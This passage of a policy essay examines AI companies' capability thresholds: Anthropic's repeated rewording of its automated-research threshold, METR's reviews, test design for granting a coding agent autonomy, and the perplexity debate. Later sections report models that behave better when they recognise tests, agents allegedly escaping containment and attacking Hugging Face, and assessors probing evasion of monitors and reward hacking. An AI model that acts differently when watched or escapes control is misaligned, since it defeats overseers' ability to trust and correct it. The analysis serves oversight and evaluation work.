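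To its credit, Anthropic made the change before it reached the higher levels, and explained it candidly. It also rejected the less visible option of defining the later safeguards so loosely that compliance would be easy, because it judged that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Openly changing a requirement is better than setting one that nothing fails, because people can at least object to the change.

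Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic can't yet match their precautions. Both promises apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research, so they depend heavily on how that threshold is worded.

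### Rewording the research threshold

Anthropic has worded that threshold in three ways within five months.

| Version | When the threshold is met |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI |
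| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without such help |

The February wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), compares AI progress with progress between 2018 and 2024. People can disagree about how fast AI improved in those years, but the period is fixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five weeks later, instead uses progress in a world where AI contributes little to research. This is closer to what the company wants to know, but the company has to estimate how fast progress would be in that world. Anthropic called the April revision mostly a clarification, with some substantive changes to reflect its original intent.

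The July revision dealt with a case that the April wording had left open. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold gain per year. Suppose ideas become harder to find, so that a year without AI would now bring only a threefold gain, and AI raises it back to ninefold. Measured against the threefold rate, the company is making two years' progress in one (3 × 3 = 9), which would arguably have met the April threshold. It does not meet the July threshold, which would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

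Anthropic explained that the threshold, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize", is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI produces still better AI at an increasing pace. If progress is steady, there may be no reason to expect it to speed up. This explanation is coherent and unusually specific. But a company in that position would still depend on AI for half its pace, which is a good reason for closer oversight, and July's change made the threshold harder to cross. A smaller edit had the same effect by requiring that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, when in April it was enough that it "could".

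The people who proposed these changes could probably see relevant evidence. Anthropic's February risk report already drew on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The July wording took effect on the 8th, and the next risk report applied it to the models the company had on the 15th.

### The August risk report and a factor of 1.97

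Anthropic's evidence changed along with the wording. The February report had relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the models. METR (2026) judged that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum to be distinguished from one another. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

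Because tests and surveys gave little guidance, much depended on estimates of how much AI was speeding up progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public report said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the private version as less definite, with a central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

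The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. In the policy's example, these values correspond to a 76-fold and an 81-fold gain in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including more of Anthropic's unreleased models raised a later estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That increase is more than six times the difference between 1.97 and 2.

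METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give early warning. Crossing it would have had practical effects, because Anthropic must give the full version of a report to an outside reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers need to assess the risk. METR reviewed this section anyway, with Anthropic's cooperation, but a company can decline to repeat a voluntary review.

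Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by deciding beforehand how to treat uncertainty. The policy requires a doubling but doesn't specify whether the best estimate has to reach two or a fair chance of reaching two is enough. For a capability threshold, the cautious rule is to treat it as crossed unless the company can rule that out, as OpenAI did with Astra. The private report's wording would have settled the matter in August under that rule.

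The July rewording probably did not determine the August result. The public report compared the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, the same comparison the April standard used, and the central estimate was below two. Outsiders would not have to work this out for themselves if the company had reported the result under both wordings, as the remdesivir researchers did with their two outcomes.

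### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

METR's second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the following months. METR staff studied internal data and interviewed researchers between 12 August and 29 October, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They thought AI probably accounted for around 80% of the increase by October, and confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation.

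The main public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rough calculation from that interval gives a chance of between a third and slightly over a half that the true figure was above two. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the interval covers only errors in the models' scores. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

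Someone who wanted a different answer could have chosen a different measure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how this could be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, alongside computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. She estimates that a sustained doubling might require labour to be about ten times as productive. A threshold that referred only to a "dramatic" speed-up could therefore have been met or missed depending on whether people counted labour or progress. Anthropic settled that question in advance, since the April and July versions both count progress.

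Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argued on 6 November that the threshold had already been crossed. The remaining doubt is about the baseline, because METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The July amendment improved the test on this point by comparing progress with the fastest sustained rate, though it also made the threshold harder to cross.

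In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Cotra). On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

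The policy had allowed for expected progress since April, so this decision did not change the rule. It was also inconvenient for the company, because it brought the stricter duties into force. But the policy doesn't say how soon the company must expect the doubling or how confident it must be. Anthropic could have reached the same finding in August, when it already thought it might have passed a factor of two, or put it off until the following spring. A clause such as "more likely than not within six months" would have fixed the timing much more precisely.

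### Judging the revisions

Anthropic dated each of these revisions and gave some explanation for it, which is more than most researchers did for the trials in the COMPare project. The revisions differ in what evidence the company could already see and which decisions they affected.

| Revision | Relevant results already visible? | Decisions affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication becomes a checkpoint (October 2024) | Some tests, but no model reported over the threshold | Later ones | Removes an automatic safeguard |
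| Affirmative case replaces fixed tests (October 2024) | As above | Later ones | Shifts the burden of proof to safety, but leaves the tests open |
| No promise to define the next level's tests early (March 2025) | Probably | A duty that was nearly due | Removes the duty |
| Security standard excludes more insiders (May 2025) | Probably | One that took effect eight days later | Narrows the standard |
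| Unilateral pause removed (February 2026) | Yes, models had approached some thresholds | Later ones, at higher levels | Removes the main consequence |
| Research threshold reworded (April 2026) | Probably | The next risk report | Mixed |
| Research threshold reworded again (July 2026) | Probably | A report on models in use a week later | Makes the threshold harder to cross |

The October 2024 changes come closest to legitimate amendments. The two from spring 2025 and the one from July 2026 are the weakest because they affected imminent decisions, though the July change has a good technical reason. The removal of the pause was open and came before the decisions it affected, but those were the decisions the pause existed for, which shows that an amendment can follow a fair procedure and still leave very little of the original commitment.

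Critics can also point out that most of the changes loosened a requirement, whereas corrections of honest mistakes should sometimes tighten one. Anthropic has tightened some rules, mainly about process. In April 2026, for instance, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections in its August report and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

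The strictest standard in medicine requires that a threshold be changed only by people who have seen none of the trial's results. A drug company can meet this standard by keeping the results from its own staff until the trial ends. An AI company seldom can, because the people who build a model use it every day and know roughly how good it is. It therefore has to rely more heavily on the other protections.

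### A rule for amending the coding agent's threshold

The company with the coding agent can do better than this because its trial has a beginning and an end. Before the trial starts, it should write down who may amend the terms, and choose someone who doesn't see the running count of faults. It should record each amendment in a log that nobody can edit afterwards, with the date, the reason and the number of tasks the agent had completed.

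Changes that make the permission harder to get can take effect at once. If an engineer notices halfway through that the test doesn't count faults in database migrations, the company should start counting them. Changes that make the permission easier to get should wait for a new trial with new tasks. This will occasionally delay a good agent by several months. The company can shorten the delay by continuing to record everything the agent does and using those records to choose the next threshold, as long as it doesn't reuse the same tasks to decide whether the agent has met it.

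For a capability threshold, the cautious direction is reversed. A company can lower the level that triggers safeguards immediately, but it should wait to raise it until it has assessed its current models under the old level. It should publish the results under both levels for one further round. Anthropic already has the beginnings of such a rule in its safety roadmap, a list of public goals for its safeguards. The company promises there to try to avoid making a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach it. That promise doesn't cover the thresholds themselves, and extending it to them would be a useful ninth amendment.

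## How a system can pass without deserving more autonomy

A company can apply its threshold exactly as written and still give more autonomy to an unreliable agent. The team may keep testing versions until one passes, or reuse a test until the agent has memorized the answers. The test may measure the wrong thing, or the agent may behave better during the test than afterwards.

### Trying until something passes

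If a bad agent has a chance *a* of passing a test, its chance of passing at least one of *k* independent tests is

1 − (1 − a)^k.

If a system that doesn't deserve more autonomy has a 5% chance of passing each time it is tested, it has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries and a 40% chance in ten. The stopping boundaries used in adaptive trials account for repeated looks at one set of results, but not for a team that fails, collects new results and starts again.

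It isn't always obvious that a trial is a repeat. A team might reword the agent's instructions after each failure and call the result a new version. If the wording makes no difference, the tenth version is the same agent on its tenth try. Or a company might invite ten suppliers to enter one agent each. Each supplier gets only one attempt, but if all ten agents are bad, the company still has a 40% chance of approving at least one.

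The company can fix this by setting one error limit for the whole series. If it expects at most ten attempts, it can allow each a 0.5% chance of a false pass. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, each trial then requires 5,296 clean tasks instead of 2,995, and the good agent from the earlier examples passes only 59% of the time instead of 74%.

A company that can't predict the number of attempts can allow a 2.5% chance of a wrongful pass on the first, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous allowance on each one after that. The total then never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. The first trial takes 3,687 clean tasks, and each later trial takes about 693 more than the one before. A team that has improved its agent may resent the extra tasks, but they are a modest requirement for another attempt.

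Either method requires the team to sign a register before each trial. Otherwise, the team can abandon a trial after two early faults, call it a rehearsal and leave it out of the count.

### When a hopeless product is worth submitting

A supplier decides whether to enter a trial partly by comparing what it costs with what a pass would earn. If the trial costs C, passing earns R and a hopeless product passes with probability *a*, the expected profit from submitting it is a × R − C. The supplier loses money on average only if

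a < C/R.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, showed that a regulator can keep out undesirable products by committing to a test with this ratio as its error rate. He estimated the ratio at about 15% for an average Phase III drug trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval. For the average trial, the customary 5% is therefore strict enough to discourage a company that knows its drug is useless.

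An evidence threshold can be too lenient when a pass is very valuable. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million trial that a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval earns $100 million, submitting the useless drug loses $5 million on average. If approval earns $1 billion, submitting it gains $40 million on average. Suppose there are also 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug passes 80% of the time. If companies submit them all, about 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. Reducing a useless drug's chance of passing to 0.5% would make it unprofitable to submit, even when approval earns $1 billion.

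The same calculation works for an AI product. Suppose a supplier spends $20,000 to enter its coding agent in a customer's trial and earns $1 million if the agent passes. C/R is 2%. Under a 5% test, a supplier that knows its agent is bad can expect to earn $50,000 for the $20,000 it spends, so it should enter. The customer could lengthen the trial to 3,911 clean tasks, which lowers the chance of a false pass to just below 2%. Or it could keep the 2,995-task trial and require a $32,000 deposit, which the supplier loses if the agent fails. A bad agent fails 95% of the time, so its supplier would lose an average of $30,400 from the deposit, just enough to make entering unprofitable. A supplier with a good agent would lose about $8,300 on average, a small amount compared with its expected earnings of $740,000.

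If retries are cheap, the test must require more clean tasks. Most of the $20,000 might go on connecting the agent to the customer's systems, so that a second attempt costs only $2,000. For that attempt C/R is 0.2%, and it takes 6,212 clean tasks to deter the supplier of a bad agent. The expense of clinical trials gives drug regulators some protection against repeated attempts, but a software supplier may be able to run another trial overnight. A customer therefore probably needs a stricter test than a drug regulator does, or a limit on the number of attempts.

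The rule discourages a supplier with a bad product only if the supplier knows it is bad. An optimistic founder will enter anyway, and so will a supplier that wants the publicity. Cautious suppliers may stay away even when the odds slightly favour them, and Bates and colleagues note that some of these suppliers will have good products. The rule also leaves out the harm a bad product does to the customer. If C/R is 15% but a fault could be very expensive, the customer should use a much lower error rate based on its own potential losses.

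*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) explains that a supplier's decision to pay for a trial also reveals something about its private beliefs. If the test is strict enough to make bluffing unprofitable, a supplier that enters probably has some confidence in its product.

Within a single company, C may be close to zero for the people who want the agent to pass. The team that built the agent gets the credit if it passes, while engineers elsewhere spend their time checking its work. Charging those hours to the team's budget would make the team think harder before submitting a weak version.

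### Paying for evidence in stages

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the rule to rewards that a supplier earns in stages as evidence builds up. It uses the same kind of running score as the gambler's fortune in the anytime-valid tests. If the product is bad, the score has at most a one in *a* chance of ever reaching *a*, so a reward of *r* for reaching that level pays out at most *r/a* on average. If these average payouts add up to no more than the entry cost *C*, a supplier can't expect to profit from a bad product, whenever it chooses to stop.

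For the supplier that spends $20,000, a customer could offer a small contract first and larger ones as the evidence grows.

| Evidence score | Tasks needed with a clean record | Value of the new contract | Most that a bad agent earns from it on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,327 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| 50 | 4,345 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| 200 | 5,884 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |

The last column adds up to $20,000, so a bad agent can at best break even on average. A good agent starts earning after 3,327 tasks rather than the full 5,884. This suits permissions granted in stages, as long as the later stages involve more of the same work.

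### Tests that developers know too well

Repeating a trial on the same tasks gives weaker evidence than running it on new ones, because developers learn from the agent's failures. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 200 test tasks, and its developers study the failures and correct 20 of them. The score rises from 80% to 90%. If each correction, such as a note about an oddly named file, helps with only one task, the agent will still fail about 20% of new tasks.

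Hiding the tasks gives only limited protection, because developers can learn about the answers from their scores. For example, a test for an AI code reviewer might have 1,000 changes, half of them faulty. The developers see only their total score, never the answers. They submit 400 sets of answers generated by coin tosses. Each set scores close to 50%, but by luck some score slightly higher and others slightly lower. The developers reverse every answer in the sets that scored below half, so a score of 48% becomes 52%. Then they take a majority vote of all 400 sets on each change. The vote gets about 69% right on this test and about 50% on any other.

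Ordinary development can inflate a score without anyone intending it. A team tries many small changes to an agent and keeps those that raise its score on the same 1,000 test cases. Some of these changes are real improvements and others just happen to suit those cases, and the team can't tell which are which from the score.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and five other computer scientists proposed the reusable holdout, a way to get more use out of a hidden test. Developers can study a set of practice tasks, while a program holds the hidden ones. When the developers submit a version, the program compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores roughly agree, the developers see only their practice score, which they already knew. If the scores differ by more than a set tolerance, the program reports the hidden score with a small random error added. Each report of a hidden score uses up part of a fixed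 allowance, and when the allowance runs out, the developers need a new test.

The 400 random sets of answers would mostly have scored close to half on both the practice and hidden tasks, so the developers would have learned almost nothing. The method is useful during development, when a team wants to know whether its agent has gone from 80% to 85%. It is much less useful for faults that occur once in 1,000 tasks, because random error would hide differences that small.

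The company should base the decision on tasks that nobody has seen. It has a steady supply because engineers request new changes every week. Other developers have more trouble finding new tests, and the tests become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

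### The dispute over text prediction as a yardstick

A test can measure the wrong thing even if it is fresh, hidden and impossible to repeat. In November and December 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether one measure could support limits on AI development. These limits would be capability thresholds, so the worry is that a score could barely change while a model becomes more dangerous.

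*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so people use either number. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50%.

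OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He argues that tests of particular skills soon stop being useful, whereas perplexity has stayed informative.

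OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning that models write out. This is still a suggestion for a commitment. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that the proposal doesn't specify the limit or the milestone, or explain who would check compliance.

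Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss. One problem is that each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable.

Differences in how models divide text into tokens make this worse. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would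 easily correct this part of the problem. Measuring every model on the same text would also help, if the companies could agree on text that none of them had trained on.

Kaplan's other main objection is harder to fix. Companies measure loss after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code, and the pretraining loss doesn't reflect what it learns from this later training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

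| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same thing on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

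*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss alone would therefore have missed most of the company's progress in that period. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so the measure may be more useful now.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He measured how well the pretrained versions of 19 downloadable reasoning models predicted text written after all of them had finished training, which gave their perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a public version of the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a confidence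 interval from 35% to 75%. If the result also holds for the leading companies' private models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies had a reason to put all their effort into later training.

A company could also cheat. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could be as capable as any other model. A subtler cheat would make a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without harming the abilities the company wanted. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives.

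The argument for Pachocki's proposal is stronger than these exchanges suggest. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning will see less of what it is doing. So even if loss is a poor guide to a model's overall ability, it may be a fairly good warning that current monitoring is about to become less effective, which is what Pachocki's milestone is about.

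Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are better things to measure, though Anthropic's trouble with its threshold for automated research shows how hard the last one is. Companies could combine the two proposals by agreeing to stop if either the loss or the capability score crossed its limit. With limits of 0.89 for loss and 145 for the capability score, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the loss limit and o3 the capability limit. But an agent should have to pass every measure before it is given more autonomy.

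Before the company with the coding agent chooses a threshold, it should test its measure on cases where it already knows the answer, much as Kaplan checked loss. If it plans to count reverts, it could take 20 old changes that caused serious incidents and see how many engineers reverted. If engineers fixed 12 of the 20 with a further change instead, a count of reverts would have missed 60% of them.

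### Agents that behave differently when tested

Even the right measure fails if an agent behaves well only during the test. In 2025 researchers found that leading models could often distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. Developers have also seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and sometimes behave better as a result. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training as they improve.

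Models also sometimes mistake real situations for tests. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In some cases the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, and it discounted signs that the systems were real. An agent that makes this mistake may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

An agent can make test results misleading without recognising every test. Suppose a bad agent causes one serious fault in 1,000 ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of test tasks and makes no faults on those. Its fault rate in the test is then one in 10,000, the same as the good agent's, and it passes the 2,995-task trial 74% of the time instead of 5%. A clean record is equally likely from either agent, so it shouldn't change how strongly the engineers suspect that the agent is bad.

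They don't know what share of the tasks the agent recognised. If they knew it was 90%, they could compensate by using ten times as many tasks, or nearly 30,000.

Researchers can make tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real requests instead of inventing them. They can also give an agent the same task with and without signs that it is a test, and compare the results. A difference is a clear warning, but finding none is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers may have left in a clue they didn't notice. Finding no remarks about being tested in the agent's reasoning is also weak evidence, and draganover's evidence suggests it will get weaker as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

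### Supervised trials on real work

In a supervised trial, the coding agent does the company's real work, so there is no separate test for it to recognise. An engineer still approves every merge, and the company counts the faults that would have reached customers without that approval. The tasks include the dull and badly described requests that test designers tend to leave out, and they are new every week, so developers can't learn the answers.

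The agent's record under supervision is probably the best evidence the company can get before it grants the permission, but the agent may be able to tell that somebody is checking its work. If it is more careful when it has to request approval, the record will be better than its unsupervised work would be. Reviewers also miss faults, like the testers who let most of the dangerous commands through, and the engineers may hold back kinds of work that they would give the agent once it could merge alone.

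The company can deal with part of this by hiding the review. It could give the agent the same instructions and the same merge command every time, and hold all its changes for a day before they reach customers. For a random half of the changes, the agent would see a notice that an engineer must approve the merge. For the rest, the merge would appear to go straight through, and an engineer would check the change during the day's delay. The company could then find out whether the agent makes more faults when it sees no reviewer, which it couldn't learn from an ordinary test.

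Such a comparison works only for fairly common faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the fault rate from 2% to 4%, the company needs about 1,140 changes in each half. To detect a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, it needs about 23,500 in each half, which would take nearly five years in total at 10,000 merges a year. For rarer faults, the company has to rely on limiting what the agent can reach.

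Those limits have to be in place before the trial starts, because a trial on real systems can cause damage. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. The state says that in July hundreds of them escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for more than two days. Even a supervised trial gives an agent some access to the world, so a company should decide what the agent can safely access as carefully as it would decide whether to grant the permission itself.

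## Who judges the evidence and what makes the commitment binding

A company can run a sound trial, get a clear result and then ignore it. Suppose the coding agent fails its test just after the managers promised investors lower review costs. Nobody outside the company knows about the threshold, and the managers who set it also decide whether to follow it.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that suits people best when they announce it no longer suits them best when they have to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in 1977, with building on a flood plain as one example. A government that wants nobody to build there announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government pays. People expect this and build anyway, so the announcement fails even if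 the government was sincere when it made it.

An AI company's promise to pause has the same weakness. It costs little when the company makes it, and it earns trust from customers, staff and governments. The cost comes later, when a model is ready and competitors are about to release theirs. Let K be the cost of keeping the promise at that point, P the loss if outsiders discover that the company broke it, and d the chance that they do. A company that considered only its own interest would keep the promise if

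K < d × P.

Suppose keeping a promise would delay a developer by three months and cost it $500 million, while being caught breaking it would cost $2 billion in lost business. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected loss from breaking the promise is $400 million, so the developer breaks it. Publication and outside judges make discovery more likely, and at 30% the expected loss is $600 million, so the developer keeps the promise. Law and liability increase the loss from being caught. A matching promise by competitors reduces the cost of delay, because customers have fewer alternatives.

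People at AI companies also care about keeping their word and avoiding disasters, so they may keep promises that fail this test. But such promises depend on the same people staying in charge.

If crossing a threshold has severe consequences, they can also bias the judgement of whether it has been crossed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its scaling policy. Crossing a threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Anthropic responded by reducing the consequences. It could also have given the judgement to someone who wouldn't bear them.

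### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report in two cases. One is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review may be private and may cover only part of the report. The other is when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that readers can't tell whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report omits that much. At least 200 employees see the full version and can object if they think the public one leaves out too much. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, so its next report, due by February 2027, should need a review if the redactions are extensive.

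Under Anthropic's rules, the company selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and can't have a financial interest in the company. They shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. They see the whole report, apart from rare legal exceptions, though Anthropic may divide it among several reviewers. They must protect secrets such as a model's size and design, but can otherwise publish any criticism, including of the redactions.

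These rules should help the public learn whether an assessment is sound, but they give reviewers no power over the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board does, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided what to do with the models. They then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board sees the report. In a drug trial, by contrast, the data monitoring committee can recommend stopping before the company has seen the results.

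The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to answer a reviewer who disagrees. In August the company again rated the risk from automated research as low, although METR had criticised the February report's case for that rating. Anthropic may have been right, since METR agreed with the August rating, but METR's earlier criticism had no automatic consequence.

Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to review such reports. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, because reviewers would know there was demand for their services.

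### What METR could report from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is good evidence of how much such a review can examine. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one.

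METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

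Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the argument. The benchmark evidence they can examine is less decisive than the conclusion. Bot Mutiny notes that METR's benchmark estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup falls to 1.4-fold when it includes models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

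Even so, the access gave the public information it could not otherwise have had, such as METR's calculation of 1.97 from figures in the private risk report. The right to disclose redactions is also an improvement on some earlier agreements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

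A company that can block or cut reviewers' findings can make reviews misleading even if every published word is true. If half of all reviews were unfavourable and companies blocked four in five of those, 83% of the published reviews would be favourable. If reviewers can always report that a company blocked or cut their findings, readers can at least allow for what is missing.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

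OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards from within.

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that control them, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
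- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment, controls its report and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings.

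However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public can't see those results when OpenAI moves a model from research to staff use and first gives it much more freedom. The committee can see them, so the protection depends on how willing the committee is to intervene.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

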